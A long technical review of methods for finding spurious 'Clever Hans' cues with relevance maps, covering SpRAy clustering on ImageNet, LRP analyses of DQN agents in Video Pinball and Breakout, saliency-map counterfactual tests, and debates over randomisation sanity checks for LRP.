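Reading the eigenvalues by hand is manageable for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in the standard ImageNet benchmark. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020; journal version 2022), Anders, Weber and colleagues therefore developed a score that ranks the classes, so that people can start with the most suspicious ones.

Anders and colleagues make more use of the *spectral embedding*, a table with one row for each map and one column for each selected eigenvector. They draw their t-SNE pictures from the rows of this table, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues used the links between maps. The clustering algorithm takes the same rows as input, so the groups in the picture correspond closely to the assigned clusters.

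To score a class, they measure how well its clusters separate. Fisher discriminant analysis looks for directions in which the averages of the clusters are far apart and the members of each cluster are close together. With a single eigenvector, this comes down to a ratio:

separability = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)² / Σₖ Σᵢ (xᵢ − μₖ)²

Here xᵢ is the number for map i, μₖ is the average for the cluster k that contains it, and μ is the average for all the maps. For the six maps with one link between the triangles, the second eigenvector gives a separability of 0.315/0.055, or about 5.7. With no link, all the maps in a triangle have the same number, so the denominator is zero and the separability has no upper limit. The score for a class, τ, is the average separability over several clusterings, for example with different numbers of clusters.

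Anders and colleagues first tested the score on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. For each of the ten digits, they gave about 20% of that digit's training images a distinctive colour and trained a separate network on the resulting set. They then coloured every validation image. A network that had learned to associate the colour with the digit 3, for example, would tend to classify every coloured digit as a 3.

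The scores were high for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For all of these except 1, the network's accuracy on coloured images was below 30%, compared with 98 to 99% on ordinary ones. The scores clearly missed the problem with the digit 8, which scored close to zero even though its network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8.

On ImageNet, the researchers examined the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. They judged by eye whether each class contained a possible Clever Hans cue, then checked whether classes with a possible cue had higher scores than classes without one. Classes with a possible cue mostly scored higher within the top 20, but the ranking was close to chance among the random classes and the bottom 20. The researchers attribute the near-chance results to the small number of possible cues in those groups. Some of the lowest-scoring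 classes contained possible cues.

The researchers call a high score an excellent indicator of Clever Hans behaviour. The random classes suggest more caution, because they represent ImageNet as a whole, and among them the score did little to distinguish classes with a candidate from those without. The comparison also relied on the researchers' judgement of the pictures, not on a test of what the network used. The score is more useful for deciding which classes to examine first than for ruling out Clever Hans behaviour in a class.

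Among the high-scoring classes, many pictures of garbage trucks carried the same watermark, and two different watermarks appeared on pictures of cartons. One cluster for "stole" consisted of shawls on mannequins, with high relevance on the mannequins' heads. The class "laptop" had one of the highest scores because it contained many nearly identical pictures of a computer-generated laptop on a white background, with different designs on the lid.

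The researchers also found which clusters contributed most to a score by leaving out one cluster at a time and recomputing the score. In the class "swimming trunks", the two clusters that contributed most contained good examples of trunks. The cluster that ranked third of 32 contained bare male upper bodies, which the researchers regarded as a spurious cue. A tester who examined only the most distinct cluster would have missed this cue.

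### Current software

*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) introduced three open-source programs for this analysis. Zennit computes relevance maps for networks written in PyTorch, a common programming library. CoRelAy groups the maps, and ViRelAy displays the pictures, maps and clusters together in a web browser. Researchers had already used the three programs together to search millions of ImageNet pictures for Clever Hans cues.

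CoRelAy's *Example Project* builds a complete SpRAy analysis. By default, the program links each map to its 10 nearest neighbours, uses the symmetric normalised Laplacian, computes 32 eigenvalues, and divides the maps into two clusters with k-means. Users can replace any of these steps. The example computes clusterings with two, three, four and five groups, because the right number is usually unknown, and draws the results with t-SNE and a similar technique, UMAP. It analyses each class separately, but according to the example, grouping pictures by the network's answer can help explain its mistakes. Scripts written for versions of CoRelAy before 1.0.0 may need adapting.

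K-means returns two clusters when set to find two, even if the network has only one strategy, so the user has to check the eigenvalues. By default, the program does not shrink the maps, and the user has to add that step. The example project divides each map by the sum of its relevances. If the sum is negative, this reverses every sign in the map, so a region that counted against the output appears to have counted in favour of it.

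### What the clusters can miss

A rare cue may not produce a group of its own. A group is completely separate only if all the nearest neighbours of each of its maps are inside the group. With 1,000 maps and k = 7, that requires a group of at least eight maps, and with CoRelAy's default of 10 neighbours it requires at least 11. If only three maps show the cue, at least five of each map's seven neighbours are outside the group, so the eigenvalues may not reveal it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, also report that SpRAy works less well when the groups are very unequal in size.

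A common cue can also leave little trace in the eigenvalues. The Fisher vector classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by plain background in the top left of the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed this in the t-SNE plot, but it was much less apparent in the eigenvalues, so a tester who looked only for eigengaps could have missed it.

Clustering is also poorly suited to finding a cue that affects every decision in the same way. The distance between two maps depends only on their differences, so a region with the same relevance in all of them has no influence on the graph. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water around and below them in almost every picture, and its maps formed one main group with one or two weakly connected subgroups. The researchers could still see the reliance on water, because a cue that all the maps share is easy to see in any of them or in their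 average. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), which applies SpRAy to classifiers of brain scans, computes a mean map for each cluster. A tester should do the same even when the eigenvalues indicate only one cluster.

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it can fail to group pictures that share a cue if the cue appears in different places. If each map has a relevance of 1 in a single cell and 0 elsewhere, the distance between two maps is 0 when they highlight the same cell and 1.41 otherwise, whether the highlighted cells contain the same cue or unrelated ones. The horse pictures may be a mild example, since SpRAy placed the source tag in two clusters depending on the shape of the picture. A coarser grid reduces the problem but also makes it harder to distinguish a cue from whatever is next to it.

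Anders and colleagues clustered the relevance of neurons in the network's inner layers instead of the pixel maps. These neurons often respond to more complex features than single pixels. The best layer varied from class to class. The clusters separated best at the input for "laptop" and "mountain bike", and at the fourth layer for "swimming trunks". At the input, the mountain bike images shared a grey border and a watermark. Relevance in a convolutional layer still has a position, but adding it up over all positions for each type of feature would remove the location.

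The opponent's paddle in Pong would pose both of the last two difficulties. An agent that follows the paddle uses it in nearly every frame, and the paddle moves up and down the screen. Clusters of the agent's pixel maps would probably reflect the paddle's vertical position, and no single cluster would stand out as the one containing the spurious cue.

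## What relevance maps and clusters showed about two Atari agents

Besides image classifiers, Lapuschkin and colleagues studied DQNs that played the Atari games Video Pinball and Breakout. The researchers looked at relevance maps from single games, measured how the Breakout maps changed over training, and ran SpRAy on a recording of each game. The agents followed the 2015 design of Mnih and colleagues. Agents with this design play both games better than people do.

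Each agent chose a new action every four frames. Training began with entirely random actions, and the share of random actions fell steadily to 10%. After training, the agents still chose 10% of their actions at random rather than from the Q-values.

### Nudging the table in Video Pinball

A pinball player uses flippers to stop the ball from falling out at the bottom of the table. They can also nudge the table to change the ball's course, but too much nudging causes a "tilt", which the game penalises. The trained agent played by nudging alone, and it steered the ball well without ever causing a tilt.

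At the start of a game, relevance was concentrated on the ball and on a pipe-shaped element at the top right of the table. The agent moved the ball to this pipe and passed it through four times. Each pass scored points, and the fourth earned an extra ball. (Lapuschkin and colleagues call this reward a multiplier in their main text and an extra ball in the more detailed appendix.) Icons at the bottom of the screen, which changed with each pass, also had high relevance during this phase.

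After the fourth pass, relevance shifted from the icons to a similar pipe at the top left. The agent nudged the ball across and kept bouncing it through the left pipe. This order was sensible because the game gives no more extra balls until the player loses one, and the left pipe is worth as much per pass as the right one. Each pass also increases a bonus that the player receives on losing the ball.

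The flippers had no relevance at any point in the game, and the researchers conclude that the agent ignored them completely. They are claiming both that the agent didn't operate the flippers, which a log of its commands is enough to check, and that seeing the flippers didn't influence its choices. The relevance maps are evidence about the second claim, but a feature can influence a choice and still have low relevance. Erasing the flippers from saved frames and recomputing the Q-values would settle whether seeing them had an influence, but the paper reports no such test.

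The icons are worth testing in the same way. The agent sees only four frames, which cover a fraction of a second, so it cannot remember how often the ball has passed through the pipe and must get the count from the screen. If a tester changed the icons to those that appear after the fourth pass while the ball was still on the right, an agent that relied on them should start moving the ball to the left. The icons would not be a spurious cue, because they show information the agent needs.

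Nudging is a rule exploit because the agent responds to the ball and the scoring elements, which are central to the game, and uses a control that the game provides. But in the discussion section of the journal version, Lapuschkin and colleagues list nudging with the horse tags and the aeroplane padding under "'Clever Hans' strategies or undesired behaviors". They describe it there as a game loophole, so it is unclear which of the two labels they meant for it.

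They expect the agent to do well until somebody updates the game to prevent excessive nudging. That update would change the rules, so their forecast is also consistent with the agent exploiting a rule.

### The ball, the wall and the tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and scores by destroying them. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball can get above the bricks and destroy many of them with little effort from the player.

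Early in a game, almost all the relevance was on the ball. The paddle had high relevance only briefly, when the falling ball was close to it. The ball doubles in speed when it first hits a brick in the third row, and at that point the agent began to aim for the leftmost column. The maps now highlighted both the ball and the place where the agent was digging. Once the ball had broken through, a cloud of high relevance remained above the wall, even while the ball was below it.

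Lapuschkin and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that this cloud clearly reveals the agent's strategy. Each map explains the highest Q-value, which estimates future points. A ball above the wall scores many points, so an accurate estimate could depend on that area even if the agent were not trying to send the ball there. The agent's aim at the leftmost column, which anyone watching the game can see, is better evidence of a strategy.

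The researchers' own measurements of the Q-values give another reason for caution. They computed how much the choice of action mattered in each frame:

Δq = (q_max − q_min) / q_max

Here q_max and q_min are the highest and lowest Q-values for that frame. If they are 5 and 4.9, Δq is 0.02, and if they are 5 and 2.5, it is 0.5. In the fully trained network, Δq was close to zero except when a falling ball had reached the height at which the agent had to act. So in most frames every action had nearly the same Q-value, and a map of the highest one reveals little about the agent's choice, while maps of frames with a large Δq would be more informative.

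### Measuring relevance over training

To find out when each object became relevant, the researchers trained six Breakout networks for 200 epochs of 100,000 updates each. They saved a snapshot after every epoch, for a total of 1,200 snapshots. A fully trained network then played for 2,000 frames, from which the researchers took 500 early frames and 500 late ones. They gave every snapshot these same frames because the early snapshots would never have reached a tunnel in their own games, so the tunnel's relevance could not have been measured.

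This design calls for up to 1.2 million maps, far too many to inspect, so the researchers reduced each map to one number per object, its *relative relevance*:

r = (relevance on object / total relevance in frame) × (area of frame / area of object)

A value of 1 means that the object has the average relevance per pixel. Dividing by the total relevance corrects for better-trained networks usually predicting higher Q-values. Suppose a region of 36 pixels around the ball has 10% of the relevance in a frame of 84 by 84 pixels. Its relative relevance is 0.10 × 7,056/36 = 19.6. A tunnel of 144 pixels with the same 10% has a relative relevance of 4.9. The measure is therefore suited to following one object over time, but a higher value for the ball than for the tunnel does not mean that the ball has more relevance in total.

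The ball and paddle regions were rectangles with a two-pixel margin. The researchers measured the ball only when it was below the bricks, and the paddle only when its rectangle did not overlap the ball's. The tunnel consisted of the cleared pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall.

The ball's relative relevance rose first, and the paddle's followed a few epochs later. The tunnel's relevance began to grow after 40 to 50 epochs and levelled off around epoch 80. The ball had high relevance before the networks could play even moderately well. Lapuschkin and colleagues infer that the lower layers learn to detect moving objects before the upper layers learn how to respond to them. They suggest that such measurements could help engineers decide which part of a faulty network to work on.

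The averages over six runs are good evidence that relevance shifts in this order. The interpretation is less certain, partly because each map explains the snapshot's preferred action. That action may differ between snapshots in the same frame, so the maps can change because they explain a different output as well as because the network uses the picture differently. Early snapshots also received late-game frames unlike any in their training.

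The measure covers only objects chosen beforehand. The researchers tracked the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, all of which are part of the task. A spurious cue elsewhere on the screen would have lowered these three values slightly, but the measure would not have identified it.

### Two methods that disagree about the tunnel

Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the measurements with gradient maps from sensitivity analysis. These maps were blurrier, and the area around the ball had higher values than the ball itself, because moving the ball slightly would have changed the Q-values the most. The tunnel had no weight in the gradient maps for any of the six networks.

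The researchers treat this as a weakness of gradient maps, since LRP detected the shift to tunnel-building and sensitivity analysis did not. But the disagreement also raises a question about the LRP result, because if the gradient is close to zero at the tunnel's pixels, small changes to those pixels have almost no effect on the Q-value.

Both results could be correct, because filling in a tunnel is a large change and the gradient describes only the effects of small ones. Alternatively, part of the tunnel's relevance may have come from the neighbouring bricks. The w-squared rule, which the researchers used in the lowest layer, spreads each neuron's relevance over a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. A tunnel one brick wide is narrower than the patch, so the bricks' relevance can be assigned to the tunnel. If training made the bricks at the edges more relevant, the measured relevance of the tunnel would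 rise too.

A counterfactual test could distinguish between these explanations. The tester would fill the tunnel with bricks in the saved frames and record how the Q-values changed for snapshots from before and after the 40th epoch. The paper does not report such a test.

### Network design and replay memory

The researchers compared three network designs. The 2013 design of Mnih and colleagues has one fewer convolutional layer than the 2015 design. The third design, a small network, has all three convolutional layers but connects the last one directly to the four Q-values, without the hidden layer of 512 neurons.

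| Network | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers | Ball and paddle | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 design | 3 | 2 | Relevance rises early | Rises from about epoch 40 to epoch 80 |
| 2013 design | 2 | 2 | About 5 epochs later | Rises in two stages and ends higher |
| Small network | 3 | 1 | Relevance rises very early | No shift to the tunnel |

The small network learned to follow the ball but returned it only three times out of four, and it played worse than people. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute its failure to learn the tunnel strategy to its limited capacity for making decisions. Lack of experience could also have contributed. At that return rate, an agent makes only three returns on average before losing the ball, so it may rarely have finished a tunnel and seen how many points that earns. Training the small network on recordings from a better player would help separate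 the two explanations.

Relevance shifted to the tunnel with all three replay memory sizes the researchers tried (50,000, 1 million and 5 million time steps), but the size affected how the shift happened. With the smallest memory, it began earlier and was more gradual, and less relevance ended up on the tunnel. With the largest, it came later and more abruptly, and relevance became more concentrated there. The researchers' explanation is that a large memory holds the agent's poor early games for a long time, while a small one has too little room for examples of good late play.

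In experiments by Suau and colleagues, DQN agents that kept more old experience in memory were less likely to learn habits that failed when the agents left their usual path. A memory that delays a good strategy may therefore also protect the agent against a spurious cue, although nobody tested this in Breakout.

### The agent that does not serve

Breakout does not launch a new ball until the player presses the fire button. Late in a game, after losing a ball, the trained agent sometimes failed to press the button. If all its actions came from the Q-values, the game never resumed.

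In Lapuschkin and colleagues' example, this happened at time step 764. Relevance on the paddle peaked about ten steps earlier, as the agent moved right to intercept the falling ball, and had a smaller peak about four steps earlier, when the ball got past. The paddle was then partly hidden at the right-hand edge of the screen, and its relevance dropped to almost nothing. Moving right still had the highest Q-value. The paddle could go no further, so the picture stayed the same. Because the network always computes the same output from the same input, the agent kept selecting that action.

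The random actions kept this from happening in ordinary play. If they are spread evenly over the four available actions, the agent presses fire by accident once every 40 decisions on average. The agent loses no points during a short pause, so the final score would hardly reflect the failure.

The researchers say the deadlock happened because the agent had little experience of a screen almost cleared of bricks, and because what it had learned about the fire button early in training did not carry over to that situation. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from the relevance maps, which illustrate a failure already visible in the play. The drop in the paddle's relevance is also hard to interpret, because a paddle half off the screen has fewer pixels to receive relevance.

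According to the paper, the agent fails to serve at this stage if the paddle is not roughly in the centre. This suggests a further explanation, that the agent learned to press fire in response to a centred paddle. That cue would be spurious, because whether to serve depends on whether a ball is in play, not on where the paddle is. Relying on it would be the closest thing to a Clever Hans effect in the Atari part of the study. A tester could easily check this inference by taking saved frames without a ball, placing the paddle at different points along the bottom, and recording the Q-value of firing. Doing this with both a full wall and a nearly empty one would separate the effect of the paddle from the effect of the missing bricks.

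### Clustering two recorded games

For the SpRAy analysis, the researchers recorded about 95 seconds of play in each game. This gave 931 time points for Breakout and 941 for Video Pinball, each with a game frame and a relevance map for the agent's chosen action. They clustered the frames and the maps separately.

| Game | Eigenvalues of the relevance maps | Eigenvalues of the raw frames |
|---|---|---|
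| Breakout | Two close to zero, then two fairly large gaps | A series close to zero |
| Video Pinball | Three very close to zero, then a smaller but distinct gap | A series close to zero |

The Breakout maps formed two or three groups. The largest covered the early game, up to about time point 300, when most of the wall was intact. A smaller, clearly separate group began at about time point 850, after the agent had finished the tunnel and got the ball above the wall.

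In Video Pinball, the first group contained maps from the beginning of the game, when the agent was working at the top right. Two more groups came from the period at the top left, which took up about half the recording, one for when the ball was high and one for when it was low. Near the end, at about time point 880, the agent lost control of the ball and had to start again.

Lapuschkin and colleagues took the many small eigenvalues of the raw frames as a sign that the frames fell into many small clusters. In Breakout, each destroyed brick changes the picture permanently, so frames from the same part of the game resemble one another for reasons unrelated to what the agent is doing. A relevance map leaves out most of the wall when those bricks have little relevance. The researchers conclude that SpRAy can isolate phases of play that are harder to recognise in the frames.

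The Atari analysis tested whether SpRAy recovers a known structure, using one recording per game. The researchers had already identified the phases by watching the games and looking at individual maps, and they expected SpRAy to find them again. The analysis revealed no new fault, whereas in the aeroplane pictures SpRAy led them to a cue they had missed. They did not change either agent on the basis of the clusters.

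The two groups from the left side of the pinball table also show that a cluster need not correspond to a strategy. The agent was doing the same thing throughout that period, but the maps formed two groups because the ball was in two places. The same weakness split the horse tags by the shape of the picture, and it matters more in games, where most of the relevant objects move.

### Neighbours that are only moments apart

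The time points in the recorded play were about a tenth of a second apart, and little changes on the screen in that time. The researchers do not give k, the number of nearest neighbours, for the games. If they kept the rule from the photographs, k was about 7, and a map's nearest neighbours may simply have been the maps from just before and just after it, a problem that a collection of photographs does not have. This is an inference from the settings, not a finding of the paper.

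The raw frames may have formed one continuous sequence rather than many small clusters. If each of 931 time points were linked only to the three before it and the three after it, the graph would be a single chain with no separate groups. The first twenty eigenvalues of its normalised Laplacian would still all be below about 0.01, with no clear gap among them, which is similar to what the researchers found for the raw frames. K-means would cut such a chain into successive stretches of time, which would look like phases of play even if the agent had behaved the same way throughout.

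The relevance maps do not fit this explanation so well. They produced two or three small eigenvalues followed by a distinct gap, which a chain would not produce. Two of the pinball groups, one with the ball high and one with it low, came from the same period, as the ball went up and down, so the members of each group were not simply neighbours in time. The first pinball group took up about 30% of the recording. The time points up to 225 account for only 24%, and those from 880 onwards bring the total to 30%. This suggests that SpRAy grouped the end of the recording with the beginning, because the agent was again trying to regain control of the ball.

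Closeness in time may therefore explain much of the difference between the frames and the maps, but not all the structure in the maps. A better analysis would sample moments further apart. One map every two seconds would leave only 47 from a game of this length, so the researchers would need recordings of many games. They could then also check whether the same groups appear in every game. Alternatively, they could keep all the maps but forbid links between moments less than two seconds apart.

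### Clustering a network's activations

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) had already used clustering to study Atari agents in *Graying the black box*, working with activations instead of relevance maps. For each of three DQNs, they recorded 120,000 game states and the outputs of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer. They plotted the states with t-SNE, coloured the points by features such as the ball's position or the number of missing bricks, and looked for patterns.

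In Breakout, they found the same change in play that SpRAy later recovered. Three clusters covered the digging of a tunnel on the left, and once the agent entered them, it stayed there until the tunnel was finished. Four more covered the play that followed. Within each set, the clusters differed in the position of the ball, so the clusters of activations had this problem too.

Their analysis also found a cluster of states in which a bug in the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console, let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. When only a few bricks remained, the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any, and the agent did nothing to change the ball's path. Lapuschkin and colleagues' agent also played poorly on a nearly empty screen, where it failed to serve. The network's value estimates were wrong for states at the start of each game, when zeros replaced the missing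 earlier frames in the stack.

In Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers, the agent sometimes treated a diver as an enemy and shot at it. Saliency maps helped identify this failure and also suggested that the networks' value estimates depended on the digits of the score.

The score is a good candidate for a spurious cue. Breakout has two screens of bricks that are identical except for the score, each worth 448 points by Zahavy and colleagues' count. The best networks of the time scored about 450, as if they could clear the first screen but not the second. An agent that uses the score to judge how many bricks are left would do well on the first screen and go wrong on the second. Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent without the digits, but they did not test the idea by changing them. Song and colleagues later did something similar to the suggested experiment when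 they blacked out the scoreboard in Sonic. The researchers in the 2019 study could easily have computed the relative relevance of the digits, but they did not track them.

In *Visualizing Dynamics*, Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) automated part of this work for Breakout and Pacman. They point out that standard clustering methods assume independent data, but consecutive game states depend on each other, so the agent appears to jump between clusters in ways that are hard to interpret. Their version of k-means therefore assigns a state to a cluster only if the states just before and after it on the same path are also close to that cluster. They checked two states on each side, used 20 clusters, and drew arrows between the clusters to show how often the agent moved from one to another.

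This deliberately strengthens the link between moments that are close in time. It suits a researcher who wants to divide play into skills, each with a beginning and an end. A researcher looking for spurious cues needs the opposite, because an agent may use the same cue briefly at many separate points in a game, and those moments should be in one group.

In 2016, Zahavy and colleagues also compared their chosen clustering with 10,000 random ones on four criteria, such as how well it reproduced the network's value estimates. None of the random clusterings scored better. The 2019 analysis reports no such comparison. However, activation clusters do not show which pixels the network used. Zahavy and colleagues had to add hand-designed features and separate saliency maps to find out what the states in a cluster had in common, whereas a group of relevance maps already contains some of that information.

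### Later work on agents

Tools for inspecting agents have mostly taken other approaches. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several visual interfaces that help experts debug agents. One of them, DQNViz (Wang et al., 2019), focuses on the training of DQNs and uses Breakout as its example. In *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, Wells and Bednarz (2021) reviewed 25 studies, of which nine dealt with visualisation and 16 used video games. Only six tried their method on more than one example. The review doesn't include the SpRAy paper, but that is weak evidence of neglect, since the review relied on searches for reinforcement-learning terms and the paper is mainly about image classifiers.

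Documented uses of SpRAy since 2019 include Anders and colleagues' search through ImageNet and the 2025 study of brain-scan classifiers, both on images. It is uncertain whether anyone has applied the method to any other agent. The 2019 study's evidence comes from two games and from networks far smaller than those behind current language-model agents.

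## Tests of whether relevance maps identify what an agent uses

Lapuschkin and colleagues inferred from a region of relevance above the bricks that their Breakout agent was trying to get the ball there. Researchers often draw such conclusions about agents but seldom check them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers that cited work on saliency maps and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. In all 46, the researchers took a bright region to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. They gave further evidence for only three of the claims, and for one of those it was more maps from more games.

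Some claims were too vague for an experiment to disprove, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues therefore propose a fixed form for such claims: a feature is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise something specific, which leads to a specific behaviour. In Breakout, one such claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. An experimenter can test this by moving the tunnel.

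### Altering the game behind the map

Atrey and colleagues used A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, to train agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the game's state directly. The game itself therefore draws the altered screens, unlike screens with a blurred or blacked-out patch. They tested gradient maps; perturbation maps, which show how the output changes when a small region is blurred; and object maps, which show how it changes when an object is hidden. They did not test LRP.

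In Breakout, the bricks were shifted sideways and also mirrored. An agent that recognised tunnels in general should give similar maps wherever the tunnel is. Instead, the tunnel's saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern.

This counts against the explanation, but not necessarily against the map. If the network has learned about one place on the screen rather than about tunnels in general, an accurate map should change when the tunnel moves. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a different training algorithm and a different kind of map, so their agent might have passed the test. But their claim about the tunnel also relies on inferring an intention from a bright region.

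In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers changed the digits in four ways: intermittently resetting them to zero, replacing them with random numbers, freezing them, and counting down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the change, while the saliency of the score stayed close to its usual pattern. Across the three kinds of map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency never exceeded 0.29, so one accounts for at most about 8% of the variation in the other. The main text reports that the correlations for object maps were insignificant in all but one case, but the appendix lists very small p-values for three of the four. Because successive moments in a game are not independent, the small size of the correlations is more informative than either report of their significance.

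Atrey and colleagues take this as evidence against saliency-based explanations, but the maps were also useful. They highlighted the digits, which are not part of the task, and changing the digits made the agent play worse. That is good evidence of a spurious cue, although editing another part of the screen would be a useful control. The maps did not show how the agent used the digits or which changes would harm its play most.

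The third test concerned enemies in Amidar, which seemed to become brighter on the maps as they approached the player. During ordinary play, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient in the perturbation maps, with correlations between distance and salience ranging from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the relation was significant for only one of the five. Something else that varies with distance in ordinary play may have produced the original pattern.

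The tunnel and enemy tests measure how the map changes, so they don't show whether the agent's choices change. To find out whether an agent avoids nearby enemies, a tester could place an enemy at different distances in saved states and record when the agent turns away.

### Hint pixels

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, tested perturbation maps on agents with a planted cue. To compute such a map, they blur a small region of the current frame and measure

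S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the original frame, I′ is the frame with one region blurred, and π is the list of scores that the network gives the actions before converting them to probabilities. The double bars mean the length of the difference. Each point on the map is thus the result of a small counterfactual test, unlike a point on an LRP map.

The method can still miss information the agent uses. Blurring plain background leaves it unchanged, so its saliency is zero even if the agent relies on that area being empty. Blurring one region at a time can also miss information that appears in two places. If a Pong agent can get the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle, blurring one leaves the other available, so neither looks important.

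Greydanus and colleagues saw that their Pong agent's saliency was almost entirely on its own paddle as the ball approached, and concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictability of the game. Duplicate information could also explain this. So could memory, because the network had a recurrent layer that carried information over from earlier frames, and the researchers blurred only the current one.

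For the planted cue, the researchers added pixels at the top of each frame that encoded the action a strong expert agent was most likely to take. Control agents saw random values in the same pixels. Both groups learned to imitate the expert rather than to earn reward, so the experiment is closer to the copied-action tests of de Haan and colleagues than to ordinary reinforcement learning. After three million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The maps clearly differed between the groups in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders.

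The researchers knew where to look, so they also surveyed 31 students. The students watched a hint-following agent and a control agent play Breakout, first without maps and then with them, and judged which had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hint-following agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

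With the relevance maps, 18 of the 31 students chose the control agent, up from 11 with the plain videos alone. With the maps, 67.7% also identified the hint pixels as the hint-following agent's main source of information. These results are encouraging, but every student saw the plain videos first, so a second look at the agents could explain part of the improvement.

Greydanus and colleagues also used maps to investigate agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors and ignore the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agents received no penalty for being caught by a ghost, which probably explains the behavior.

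### Maps that ignore the later layers

A map can also fail because of how the method computes it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and computes the map again. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be explaining that learning. The paper randomises the layers cumulatively, starting at the output, and also one at a time while the other layers keep their trained weights.

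Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied this test to several versions of LRP on image classifiers. With the alpha-beta rule at α = 1 and β = 0, the maps hardly changed when the later layers were randomized. The maps also hardly depended on which output they were meant to explain. For one picture, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

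This happens because the rule passes on only positive shares, and each layer mixes them. Suppose every layer has two neurons, A and B. Each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron of the same name in the layer below and 40% to the other. The relevance for turning left starts entirely at A, and that for turning right entirely at B.

| Layers passed | A's share when explaining left | A's share when explaining right |
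|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.504 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 0.5008 | 0.4992 |

After four layers, the two actions have nearly the same relevance map, although their evidence came from different neurons. Allowing negative shares can prevent this. With shares of 150% and −50%, for example, the difference between the two columns doubles at every layer.

Sixt and colleagues prove the general result. Each layer's shares form a matrix, and the backward pass is the product of these matrices. If no entry is negative, then under mild conditions the product approaches a matrix of rank one, C = cγᵀ. Any relevance v entering at the top then gives Cv = c(γᵀv), the same pattern c multiplied by a number. Only that number depends on v, and rescaling the finished map removes it.

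Lapuschkin and colleagues used this rule for their Atari agents in every layer but the lowest. There they used the w-squared rule, which also has no negative shares. Having few layers may not have protected their maps. Sixt and colleagues tested a small classifier with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, much like a DQN. They propagated pairs of random relevance patterns down from the top layer and compared the results in lower layers. The median cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns, was above 0.999999. In convolutional layers they measured similarity separately at each location, so two maps could still differ in the brightness of whole regions.

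In Breakout, the map for "left" may therefore look much like the map for "right" in the same frame. The maps still change between frames because the shares of relevance depend on the picture, so they can follow the ball or a tunnel without showing why the agent chose one action over another. Anyone with the trained networks could check this by computing a map for every action in the same frames.

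The basic rule and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares the input with a reference picture, do better on this test because they keep the influence of the later layers. Using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers helped only partly. With this mixture, randomising the later layers of the network VGG-16 changed the brightness of different areas of the map but not the details within them. Sixt and colleagues did not test the selective rule that Huber and colleagues designed for agents.

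### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a team that included Lapuschkin and several other developers of LRP, criticised the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They pointed out that the test usually scores a method by how much its maps change after randomisation, so a method that produces pure noise does extremely well. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be why they pass the test.

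They also argue that a good map should stay partly the same after randomisation. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, whatever the upper layers do, so it should be irrelevant both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, whose connections carry signals past each block of layers, even the outputs stayed correlated with the original outputs after the researchers randomised one layer. This last point does not apply to DQNs of the 2015 design, which have no such connections.

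*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of sanity checks depend on the task. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed on tasks built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the answer.

These objections make randomisation a poor way to rank methods. They do not explain the identical maps for a cat and a spaniel, which Sixt and colleagues found in an intact network. Binder and colleagues' example of structure surviving randomisation in VGG-16 also used different propagation rules from the Atari study. It used a mixture of rules, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers.

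Binder and colleagues got their positive evidence by replacing regions of the picture with blurred copies and checking whether the regions with the most relevance affected the output most. Several versions of LRP clearly did better than gradient maps and gradient times input. Gradient times input is equivalent to LRP's basic rule in ReLU networks without biases, so the version of LRP that best reflects the later layers did worse than others in this test.

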